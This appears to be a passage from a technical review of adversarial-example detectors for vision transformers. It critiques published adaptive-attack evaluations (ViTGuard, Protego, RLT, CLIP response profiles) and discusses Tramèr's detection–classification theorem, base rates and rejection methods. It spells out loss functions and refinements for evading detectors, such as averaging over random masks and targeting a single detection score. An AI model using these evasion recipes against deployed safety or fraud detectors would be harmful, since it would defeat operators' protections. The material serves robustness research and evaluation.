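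An attacker can also copy the behaviour that a detector accepts as normal. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, used this idea against a test by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann that adds noise to an image and checks how the logits change. Adding noise to an ordinary adversarial example tends to raise the logit of the true class. The test had a reported TPR of 99% at an FPR of 1% on CIFAR-10.

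Roth and colleagues had considered an attacker who looks for perturbations that survive noise. In the new experiments, this attack reduced the TPR at 1% FPR from 96.6% to 3.6% for one noise level, but only to 58.4% for noise ten times as strong. Hosseini and colleagues instead calculated the average logits of clean images in the target class, both without noise (h) and with it (h′). Their attack moves an image's logits Z towards these averages:

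minimise 0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h‖₂ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + n) − h′‖₂

With a budget of 8/255 and 50 PGD steps, the TPR fell to 0.3% or less at all four noise levels. A small neural network given the same logits had detected 97.8% to 99.9% of ordinary CW examples, but it detected none of the examples from this attack at 1% FPR.

The team then trained the small network on the imitations themselves, and attacked it again with an extra term in the loss for the network's verdict. They also tried 25 rounds of attacking the detector and retraining it on the results. The TPRs were:

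| Detector's training | Imitation attack, 1% FPR | Imitation attack, 5% FPR | Adaptive attack, 1% FPR | Adaptive attack, 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation examples | 26.6% | 62.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 25 rounds of adaptive examples | 49.4% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 2.9% |

The adaptive attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector's TPR was 0.4% at an FPR of 1%, so it flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. That makes sense because the attack aims at the average clean image, while real clean images vary around that average and a few look odd.

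Hosseini and colleagues conclude that no detector can rely on logit statistics, but their evidence is narrower, since the retrained detector was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and each round used only 1,000 attacked images. Detectors that read a ViT's internal signals may still be vulnerable, because an attacker can imitate those signals too. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* shows that tiny changes to an image can make a ViT's representation of it match that of a very different image.

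### ViTGuard's adaptive test

Outsiders carried out the attacks of 2017 and 2019. The designers of the transformer and CLIP detectors below ran the adaptive attacks on their own detectors, and they have less reason than outsiders to keep improving an attack once it starts to fail.

Sun and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the masked autoencoder and both ViTGuard detectors. If x″ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the attacked image x′, their attack minimises

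J_CW + β_attn · Σₗ ‖attnₗ(x′) − attnₗ(x″)‖₂ + β_cls · Σₗ ‖clsₗ(x′) − clsₗ(x″)‖₂

J_CW is the usual CW loss. The two sums penalise changes in the attention rollout and the CLS vector between the attacked image and its reconstruction. The table compares this attack with the ordinary CW attack, for which the missed shares are those of the joint detector on the model with 16-pixel patches:

| Dataset and FPR | Ordinary CW: successes that ViTGuard missed | Adaptive CW: fooling rate without ViTGuard | Adaptive CW: fooling rate with ViTGuard | Adaptive CW: successes that ViTGuard missed |
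|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 6.5% | 55.8% | 24.3% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 0.2% | 55.8% | 6.7% | 12% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | 13.3% | 42.4% | 11.6% | 27% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 5% | 3.6% | 42.4% | 5.6% | 13% |

ViTGuard is weaker against attackers who know about it, although Sun and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "fail to compromise ViTGuard". On CIFAR-100 at the stricter threshold, it caught 56% of the adaptive attacks that fooled the classifier, down from 93.5% when the attacker did not try to evade it. Almost a quarter of all the adaptive attacks fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

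The adaptive attack was probably far from the best available. Ordinary CW fools these classifiers on nearly every image, but the adaptive version fooled them on only 42% to 56%, even before the detector was applied. Some drop is expected because the adaptive attack must also evade the detector. On Tiny-ImageNet, though, knowing about the detector barely helped at an FPR of 1%. Ordinary CW got past ViTGuard on 13.3% of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, or about 11% of all images, compared with 11.6% for the adaptive attack. An attacker who knows about the detector can also run the ordinary attack and keep whichever result works, so a properly built adaptive attack should do clearly better than ordinary CW.

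Several design choices may have held it back:

- **Too many blocks:** The attack penalises changes in all 12 blocks, but the detector reads only one. The other penalties restrict the attacker for nothing.
- **No cut-off:** The penalties keep pulling after the distances have fallen below the detector's thresholds, as in the three-image example.
- **Separate tuning:** The team chose each β with the other set to zero, and then used the two values together.
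- **Few steps:** Their ordinary CW attack ran for 30 steps. If the adaptive one did too, it had little time to balance three goals.

The attack as described also doesn't average over random masks, which is the usual way to attack a random defence. Sun and colleagues argue that random masking makes the attack's optimisation problem hard to solve in practice. That holds for an attacker who optimises against one mask and then faces another, but not for one who averages the gradient over a sample of masks at every step.

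Such a test is feasible. At the speeds Sun and colleagues report, running ten masked reconstructions through the autoencoder and the ViT takes about 26 milliseconds. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, 1,000 steps take roughly 80 seconds per image. Testing 1,000 images would then take less than a day on one GPU.

The published test also leaves out patch attacks, a significant gap because the detector was designed to catch them. An attacker who can choose any pixels within four patches might find a pattern that fools the classifier without drawing unusual attention from the model.

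### Protego's claim without a test

Wu and colleagues report no test of their claim that Protego withstands adaptive attacks, and its design gives an attacker an unusually easy target. Protego flags an image when a weighted sum of the ViT's features is positive:

w · features(x′) + b > 0

An attacker who knows w has to keep only one number, the detector's score, below zero, although the features may have up to 443,136 entries. The score's gradient passes back through the ViT just as a class logit's does, with no rounding or randomness to disturb it, so the score can serve directly as the detector's logit D(x) in Carlini and Wagner's merged classifier. Their attack on the 2017 inner-layer detector, which used a network rather than a single linear layer, needed only 34% more distortion. Protego's AUC of 0.998 against static PGD gives no reason to expect a different outcome.

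### Response profiles under a detector-aware attack

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* does report results for attacks that also target its detector, which reads CLIP's similarity scores for 70 general prompts. For a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, the AUCs were:

| Dataset and attack | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker targets the detector |
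|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.996 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10, Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| STL-10, CW | 0.982 | 0.814 |
| STL-10, Flow | 0.995 | 0.841 |

The average over the three attacks fell from 0.995 to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.986 to 0.838 on STL-10. On CIFAR-10, this means the detector rated the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one in 21% of pairs, up from 0.5%. Flow was the easiest attack to detect on both datasets when the attacker ignored the detector, but it became the hardest on CIFAR-10 once the attacker took the detector into account. A ranking based on attacks that ignore the detector is therefore a poor guide to where the detector is weak.

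Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe this as substantial remaining discrimination, which is fair as a description of how well the detector ranks attacked inputs above clean ones. But an operator needs to know how many attacks the detector catches at a tolerable FPR, and the paper doesn't give that figure for this test. If clean and attacked scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.793 would mean a TPR of about 31% at a 5% FPR and about 12% at a 1% FPR. The same detector caught 92.9% of static PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% FPR.

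The paper also doesn't give the attack's loss function or how often the attacks fooled CLIP. Without the fooling rate, a high AUC doesn't show whether the detector caught attacks that worked or ones that failed to fool CLIP because they were also optimized to lower the suspicion score. The AUCs are therefore best treated as upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them.

### Layer inconsistency under orthogonal PGD

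Yun and colleagues used the strongest type of adaptive attack of any of these teams. They ran orthogonal PGD against RLT, the detector that combines their recovery and output tests, on a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy for RLT, BEYOND and DLA, a detector that also analyses the classifier's own layers:

| Detector | ε = 0.01, 5% FPR | ε = 0.01, 50% FPR | ε = 8/255, 5% FPR | ε = 8/255, 50% FPR |
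|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.40% | 99.58% | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 98.81% | 13.80% | 48.20% |
| DLA | 62.60% | 83.70% | 0.00% | 28.20% |

Three other detectors in the comparison also fell to 0.00% at the larger budget and 5% FPR.

These robust accuracies must count every rejected image as a success for the defence, because raising the FPR to 50% is enough to lift RLT's figure from 75.40% to 99.58%. The figures at 50% FPR are of little practical use, since the detector then rejects half of all clean images. At 5% FPR and 8/255, about two thirds of attacked images received a wrong label and passed the detector, although RLT's AUCs against static attacks on this network were all at least 0.96.

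An ablation in the same paper lowers the result further. Yun and colleagues ran the attack again with one of the two detection scores removed from its goals:

| Scores that the attack tried to lower | Robust accuracy, 5% FPR | Robust accuracy, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery test and output test | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| Output test only | 17.11% | 55.30% |
| Recovery test only | 17.20% | 56.17% |

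The attacker did better by targeting only one of the detector's two tests. Yun and colleagues take this as support for their theory that lowering one test's score tends to raise the other's. That may be true, but robust accuracy is measured against the best known attack, and an attacker may choose any of the three. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 17.11%, and it could be lower if the attacker picked the most successful of the three attacks for each image.

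Another explanation is that RLT squares its scores, so unusually low ones also count as evidence of an attack. The adaptive objective in the paper's appendix lowers both raw scores with no floor, so an attack that did this too well would push them below the normal range and RLT would flag the image. A better attack would aim for the middle of the clean range. Carlini and Wagner did this with kernel density, setting the target at the median for clean images.

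All of these results are for a convolutional network, so they don't show how well RLT would resist an adaptive attack on a ViT.

### What a credible test should report

The most useful single figure is the share of images that end up with a wrong label and without a warning. For N test images that the undefended classifier labels correctly, and a set of attacks A that all respect the budget, it is:

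E = (1/N) · (number of images for which some attack in A gives f(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) ≤ τ)

With this evasion rate, a high TPR can't obscure a weak attack on the classifier, and rejections need no separate counting rule. Taking the best attack for each image also avoids the problem seen with RLT, where a poorly tuned combination obscured a stronger, simpler attack.

Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that designers use strong iterative attacks, show that an attacker with full knowledge fails, report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, test on more than handwritten digits, and release their code. Seven of the ten detectors they studied came without code. The problems in the newer tests suggest a more specific minimum:

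- **The objective:** the exact loss, with any cut-offs and weights, and how the attack gets gradients through every part of the detector.
- **Both success rates:** how often the adaptive attack fools the classifier alone, and how often it also passes the detector, at FPRs of 1% and 5%.
- **The static attack as a baseline:** the evasion rate of the ordinary attack on the same images and with the same threshold.
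- **Partial attacks:** the results of attacking each detection score separately, as well as all of them together.
- **Randomness:** the number of random draws the attack averaged over, and the result on fresh draws. If users can submit an image repeatedly, the test should also count an attack that passes on any of several tries.
- **Effort:** results for increasing numbers of steps and restarts, until more of either stops helping.
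- **Different kinds of attack:** at least one bounded attack over the whole image, one minimum-distortion attack, and one patch attack if the detector claims to stop them.

The FPR is also less certain when fewer clean images are used to set the threshold. With 1,000 images, a threshold for an FPR of 1% depends on only the ten most suspicious ones, so the true FPR could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

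An adaptive attack's evasion rate should also approach 100% as the perturbation budget grows, which can be checked without knowing how the detector works. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the image with a clean photograph of something else. The classifier will usually give the photograph its own correct label, which is wrong for the original image, and a detector with an FPR of 5% will accept 95% of such photographs. If one photograph fails, the attacker can try another. An attack whose evasion rate levels off far below 100% is therefore faulty, and its results at small budgets are little evidence of how robust the detector is.

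### Can AI agents do the testing?

Designing an attack for each new detector takes expert time, which is one reason designers' own tests often go unchallenged. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. An agent receives a defence's code and the paper describing it, and has to produce images that defeat the defence. The benchmark scores the attack automatically by measuring the defended model's accuracy on those images.

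The benchmark has 75 defences, including detectors, purification methods and forms of adversarial training. Of these, 51 are implementations from real research projects. The other 24 come from a Google self-study course, which rewrote published defences in clean, simple code for teaching. The share of defences that the two best agents broke was:

| Agent | Teaching versions | Real research code |
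|---|---|---|
| Built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Built on a stronger model | 54% | 21% |

Because the underlying ideas were similar in both groups, much of the gap came from the difficulty of working with messy, poorly documented code. The agents also had trouble turning known ideas into working programs. Some of the real defences already had published attacks, but giving the agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its success rate.

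These figures are a starting point, not a guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old and writing and debugging research code is among the skills that have improved most since then.

Code that won't run may be a more persistent obstacle. Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 211 varied defences with public code, but could get only 46 running after a few hours' work on each. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. An automated tester would face the same problem, as would anyone checking claims about a detector.

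Agents could help most before publication, when the designers still have a working copy of their system. A successful attack would show that the detector can be evaded, and anyone could confirm this by running the resulting images through the classifier and the detector. A failed attack would be much weaker evidence that the detector is robust, since even Carlini and Wagner, using an attack they had invented, failed at first against dropout.

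## When is a detector worth having alongside, or instead of, a robustly trained model?

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, given unlimited computing time, a detector that works for every perturbation up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that works for every perturbation up to ε/2. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an image and doesn't have to find the correct label.

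### Turning a detector into a classifier

In the proof, a classifier with a detector is robust on an image x, up to distance ε, if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. Two steps recover the correct label:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
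2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that it accepts, and return that image's label.

The label from step 1 is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. The search in step 2 can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find a different image x′ first, but x′ can't be far from x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

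The system accepts x′, which is within ε of x, so it also labels x′ correctly. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search makes this classifier impractical. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image can move by up to four pixel steps either way, the number of images to check has more than 143,000 digits. A gradient-based search would be faster and could be used to test a real detector. If it found an accepted image with the wrong label within ε of x, the claim about the detector would be false for that image.

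Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects any input that has an image within ε/2 of it that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker moves x by up to ε to an image that the classifier mislabels, the midpoint between the two is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is robust around x, so it labels the midpoint correctly, and the detector rejects the attacked image because the two labels differ. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

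Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr found a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the classifier's robust accuracy was 33% and the detector's was 32%.

### Checking a detector's claim

The theorem gives a quick way to judge whether a detector's results are plausible. The system fails on an image only if it mislabels the clean version, rejects the clean version, or lets an attack through. Its failure rate is therefore at most

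clean error + FPR + (1 − TPR)

A hypothetical detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 96% clean accuracy has a reported TPR of 97% at an FPR of 5%, against every attack up to 8/255. Adding the 4% classification error, 5% false positives and 3% missed attacks gives a failure rate of at most 12%, so the system is robust on at least 88% of images at 8/255. By the theorem, a slow classifier built from this system would have at least 88% robust accuracy at 4/255.

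In 2022, the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy, so the designers would have been implicitly claiming a breakthrough in robust classification. The claim is less surprising now, because the best CIFAR-10 ViT has 74.97% robust accuracy at 8/255, and its accuracy must be higher at 4/255. But the same detection rates at 16/255 would imply 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, which is 13 points higher than that model's.

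Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. In 12 cases, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one then known, by margins from 2 to 74 percentage points. Four of the 14 are methods from earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset and claimed budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
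| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues' noise test | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

Most of the 14 teams had tested only fixed attacks, but the check also raised doubts about Raghuram and colleagues' detector, which they had tested against adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, their figures implied that a classifier could reach 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2, while the best known classifier reached 10%. On MNIST, their perturbation budget was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace the image with one of a different digit, so an attack that failed must have been badly designed.

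Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector is robust. Roth and colleagues' noise test passed, even though Hosseini and colleagues had already cut its true positive rate to 0.3% or less. The benchmark also rises as robust models improve. The largest AdvXL model has 70.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 2, so feature squeezing's implied 67% at a distance of 0.5 no longer looks impossible, although AdvXL used over a billion extra training images.

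### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only detectors that work against every perturbation within the budget, so a detector that catches only PGD does not imply a robust classifier. On Tiny-ImageNet, ViTGuard's joint detector caught every successful PGD attack at a budget of 0.06 and an FPR of 5%, and the ViT had 85% clean accuracy. If the detector did as well against all attacks, the theorem would imply a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 0.03. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested five kinds of adversarial training on the same dataset, and none exceeded 19.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Those models had no large-scale pre-training, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 60 points is hard to explain that way, and ViTGuard's result is therefore believable only for PGD.

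The theorem also doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector where no fast, robust classifier can be built. Tramèr doubts that this gap is large, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Adversarially trained models can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and still fail on new ones. The construction needs no extra data, so a robust detector would have solved the data problem too. This argument is a reason to doubt such detectors, but it doesn't prove that they can't exist.

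Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover patch attacks because its proof relies on the triangle inequality. Two changes that each fit in one small patch may together cover separate parts of the image that no single small patch can cover. A detector for patch attacks could therefore be much better than any robust classifier without contradicting the theorem.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a detector that nobody tries to evade may not be worth running if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. It catches 95 attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 clean images, or 9,999. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.9%) are real. If a person spends 30 seconds on each alarm, finding those 95 attacks takes 84 hours.

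If a is the share of images that are adversarial, the share of alarms that are real is

a · TPR / (a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR)

The table keeps the same detector and the same million images but changes the attack rate. The last column shows how much harm each caught attack must have been going to do, as a multiple of the cost of handling one alarm, for the detector to pay for itself:

| Attack rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Real alarms | Break-even harm per attack |
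|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 106 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% | 1.1 |

Even if only 1 in 10,000 inputs is adversarial, a detector may be worth having in a system that checks identity documents, where one successful fraud can cost thousands of times as much as a manual check. At that rate, it makes little sense in a system that sorts holiday photographs, where a missed attack does little harm.

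Lowering the FPR helps more than raising the TPR. A perfect TPR would add only five real alarms to the 95 in the first row. For half the alarms in that row to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in 10,500 clean images. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are too few to measure a rate that low, and the ViT detector results in earlier sections are for FPRs of 1% or 5%.

Several alarms from the same source are stronger evidence of an attack than one alarm. At an FPR of 1%, an honest user who sent 100 images would have about a 0.3% chance of triggering five or more false alarms if they were independent. But false alarms often share a cause. RLT flagged 35% of clean images with added noise, so an honest user with a poor camera could look like a persistent attacker.

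When attacks are rare, adversarial training can also cause more errors than it prevents. The XCiT models lost about 8 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, which would mean 80,000 more wrong labels in a million images. If only 100 of those images were adversarial, the robust model could correct at most 100 labels. The detector rejects about 10,000 clean images, and the operator knows which images it rejected. A detector therefore reduces everyday accuracy much less when attacks are rare, provided that the attackers don't know how to evade it.

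### What happens to a rejected image?

How disruptive an alarm is depends on what the system does next. It can refuse to answer, ask for another photograph, send the image to a person, or pass it to a slower and more robust model. A website can do any of these. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that rejects a speed-limit sign and may have to hand control to the driver.

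Passing only flagged images to a robust ViT would sacrifice little accuracy on clean images. With an FPR of 1%, about 10,000 of the million clean images would go to the robust model. At a loss of 8 points, that would add about 800 wrong labels, compared with 80,000 if the robust model classified every image. But an attacker who evades the detector only has to fool the ordinary classifier, so the combination is no more robust than its detector.

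An attacker may also succeed without causing a wrong label, by making the system reject legitimate images, which could shut down an automated checkpoint. The usual robust accuracy for detectors does not capture this because it counts every rejected attack as a success for the defender. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in CCAT, which trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked images and rejects low-confidence inputs. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.4, CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy by the usual count and rejected only 1.8% of clean images. Yet for 99.3% of images, an attacker could trigger a rejection with a perturbation of 0.02 or less.

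Their alternative gives no credit for rejecting small changes. For a chosen fraction α of the budget ε, the system succeeds on an image only if it correctly labels every version within αε, and correctly labels or rejects every version between αε and ε. Setting α to 0 gives the usual count, which treats a rejection as an error only when the image is clean. Setting it to 1 treats every rejection as an error. An operator can choose a value in between according to how harmful a needless rejection would be.

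### Robust classifiers that can abstain

A detector attached to an ordinary classifier should reject every attacked image it can find, since the classifier usually mislabels them. Rejecting every attacked image with a robust classifier would discard many correct answers. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, point out that adversarially trained models classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The paper's method therefore aims to reject images that the model is likely to get wrong, whether or not they were attacked.

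The simplest rule is to reject an image when the model gives its top class a low probability. Pang and colleagues set the threshold to keep 95% of correctly classified images. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under ten-step PGD, accuracy rose from 53.6% on all images to 57.2% on the accepted ones. On an ordinary ResNet-18, accuracy stayed near 0.2%, because the attack had made the model assign high probability to wrong classes.

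A rule based on the probability of the *correct* class would have raised the robust model's accuracy to 88.8%. No deployed system can apply that rule, because it requires knowing the correct class, but Pang and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate the same probability from the classifier's features. They also tested older internal signals on a robust ResNet-18 under 100-step PGD at 8/255, where kernel density had an AUC of only 0.588 and LID had 0.660. Signals that separate attacked from clean images on an ordinary model may therefore add little to a robust one.

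Chen and colleagues built a practical version of Tramèr's converse. Their method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), uses a short attack on its own input as the test:

1. Classify the image.
2. Run ten PGD steps to try to change that prediction, moving each pixel value by at most 0.0055 (1.4 pixel steps).
3. Reject the image if the prediction changes. Otherwise, return the original label.

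Images near a boundary between classes fail this test, and many attacked images end up near one. The small radius keeps the method from rejecting too many clean images. Chen and colleagues added CPR to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using either standard adversarial training or TRADES. Robust accuracy here counts a rejected attack as a success and a rejected clean image as a failure:

| Training and rejection rule | Clean images rejected | Accuracy on accepted clean images | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
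|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, none | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Standard, low confidence | 13.0% | 90.6% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| Standard, CPR | 9.6% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, none | 0% | 82.1% | 48.7% | 15.2% |
| TRADES, low confidence | 9.6% | 86.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| TRADES, CPR | 9.6% | 86.3% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

CPR added 8 to 9 percentage points of robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, while rejecting low-confidence inputs added only 1 to 2. In the same tests, Pang and colleagues' method reached 48.8%, slightly less than low-confidence rejection with standard training.

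The higher accuracy on accepted clean images is partly misleading because it leaves out the rejected ones. CPR with standard training returned a correct label for 80.5% of all clean images, down from 84.8% without rejection. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness remains, whatever method chooses the inputs to reject.

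These results come from a fairly demanding test, in which Chen and colleagues counted an image as broken if any of several attacks succeeded. The attacks included AutoAttack and one designed to make the classifier give the same wrong label before and after CPR's PGD steps. They used 200 steps, several random starts and three step sizes, and BPDA to get gradients past CPR. Robust accuracy with standard training was 60.7% under AutoAttack alone, so accounting for the defence lowered it by only 4 points. This is probably because much of the protection is in the classifier's weights.

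CPR does less well when the attacker tries to cause rejections. When every rejection counted as an error, a model with standard training had a robust accuracy of at most 44.4% with CPR, compared with 47.6% without it. However, with perturbations up to a tenth of the budget, attackers could force almost no additional rejections, unlike with CCAT. CPR is also slower than ViTGuard. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, CPR's ten PGD steps and two predictions take about 22 times as long as ordinary classification, while ViTGuard takes about 14 times as long.

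The ResNet-20 is a small CNN with much lower robust accuracy than today's best ViTs, and CPR might add less to a stronger model. The method doesn't depend on the architecture, so testing it on an adversarially trained ViT would be straightforward.

Other methods train the classifier and the rejection rule together. *Playing it Safe* (2019), an early example, tests its method against attacks on both. *ATRO* (2020) trains against an attacker who targets both, and treats an attack on the classifier alone as a weaker case.

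### The masked adaptive ensemble

Lin, Yuan and colleagues designed their system for tasks where rejecting an image isn't allowed, such as reading road signs. Its detector only sets how much the system relies on each of two ViT encoders, one trained on clean images and the other on attacked ones.

The detector is a small ViT that receives the image and a second picture made with guided backpropagation, which traces the classifier's output back to the pixels and keeps only positive contributions. Lin and colleagues noticed that perturbations too faint to see in the image stood out in these pictures. The detector uses the second picture to adjust its attention scores before the softmax. It outputs p, the estimated probability that the image is clean.

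Each encoder then receives the image with a different random 45% of its patches hidden. For patch i, let cᵢ and aᵢ be the outputs of the clean and adversarial encoders, and let uᵢ and vᵢ be 1 if the respective encoder can see the patch and 0 if not. The combined representation is

zᵢ = (p · uᵢ · cᵢ + (1 − p) · vᵢ · aᵢ) / (p · uᵢ + (1 − p) · vᵢ)

The system averages these representations over all patches and classifies the result.

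This formula gives the detector less influence than the design suggests. If only the clean encoder receives a patch, p cancels out and zᵢ equals cᵢ, even when the detector rates the image as almost certainly adversarial. With independent masks, about 30% of patches reach both encoders, 50% reach only one, and 20% reach neither, so the detector's estimate affects only about 30% of patches.

Lin and colleagues compared the ensemble with five forms of adversarial training on ViT-Base. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the five in each column, so the scores may come from different methods:

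| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ensemble | Clean accuracy, best alternative | AutoAttack at 8/255, ensemble | AutoAttack at 8/255, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 86.8% | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.5% | 64.1% | 36.9% | 34.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.7% | 47.1% | 22.6% | 19.4% |

The 49.8% robustness in the paper's abstract is for CIFAR-10 at 4/255, half the budget in the table. The detector's estimate seems to help. Replacing the weighted combination with a simple average lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.3% to 81.9%, and robust accuracy under a related attack from 44.5% to 38.9%.

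The gains in robust accuracy are small, and the alternatives were weak. Mo and colleagues' pre-trained ViT-B reached 50.03% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 without a detector or a second encoder. It is also odd that every model in Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison lost 37 to 41 points of accuracy between clean images and attacks at 4/255, but only 3 to 5 more when the budget doubled to 8/255.

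The attacks probably missed the system's main weakness. Lin and colleagues used AutoAttack and two related attacks that adjust their settings automatically. They call these attacks adaptive, but none was designed for this defence. They don't describe any attack that raises p to give the clean encoder more influence, or any that averages over the random masks. Guided backpropagation inside the detector may also give misleading gradients. An attack that used expectation over transformation (EOT) for the masks and a smooth substitute for guided backpropagation would show whether the ensemble is more robust than an adversarially trained ViT.

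### The adversarial indicator token

A detector can also share the classifier's network. In *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks in Radio Signal Classifications*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) add a second special token, the indicator token, next to the CLS token. The model still uses the CLS token to classify the input, and it uses the indicator token to decide whether the input is adversarial.

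They tested it on radio signals, where the task is to identify the scheme that a transmitter used to encode its data. Each signal has 256 numbers, and the transformer has only four layers. Training uses clean and PGD-attacked signals and minimises

0.1 · (classification loss) + 0.9 · (detection loss)

The attacker in the tests knew about both tokens. At each step, the PGD attack followed the sum of two gradients, one to cause a misclassification and one to avoid detection, and it stopped once it had achieved both. Zhang and colleagues measured perturbations relative to the background noise and compared their model with an adversarially trained ViT that had no detector.

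When the perturbation had a tenth of the noise's power, the new model was about 10 percentage points more accurate under PGD and 13 under FGM, a one-step gradient attack like FGSM. Accuracy is averaged over equal numbers of clean and attacked signals, and an attacked signal counts as correct if the model classifies it correctly or flags it. When the perturbation was as powerful as the noise, 32% of PGD attacks on the new model succeeded without being flagged, compared with almost 100% for the adversarially trained ViT. Both models took 0.21 seconds to process 1,000 signals, so the extra token added no measurable running time.

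Some of this gain comes from the scoring, because only the new model could get points for flagging a signal. Zhang and colleagues don't report the false positive rate separately, so their results don't show how many clean signals an operator would lose.

The attack has two weaknesses. Like ViTGuard's adaptive test, it adds the losses without a cut-off. The paper also describes the second loss in PGD inconsistently. The algorithm pushes the signal away from the label "adversarial", as an attacker would want, but the accompanying text describes pushing it away from "clean", which would make detection more likely. If the code followed the text, the reported detection rates are too high.

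The idea would be easy to try on images, since a ViT with 197 tokens would need only one more. But the result may not carry over, because radio signals lack the spatial structure of photographs. A useful first test would be to add the token to an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, run orthogonal PGD at 8/255, and report the false positive rate and the share of attacks that evade both tokens.

### Choosing between them

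The choice depends mainly on whether attackers can study the system, whether it may refuse to answer, and how often attacks happen:

| Situation | Better choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reuse old attacks or copy them from other models, and people can review alarms | Detector on an ordinary ViT | Keeps clean accuracy high, and evasion is unlikely |
| Attackers have the weights, or can work out how the defence operates | Adversarially trained ViT | Still protects many images when the attacker knows everything |
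| The system must label every image | Adversarially trained ViT | A rejection counts as a failure |
| A wrong label is much worse than no label, and attackers are skilled | Adversarially trained ViT that can abstain | Catches some of the robust model's remaining errors |
| Attackers benefit from rejections | Adversarially trained ViT without abstention | Attackers can't block images by triggering alarms |
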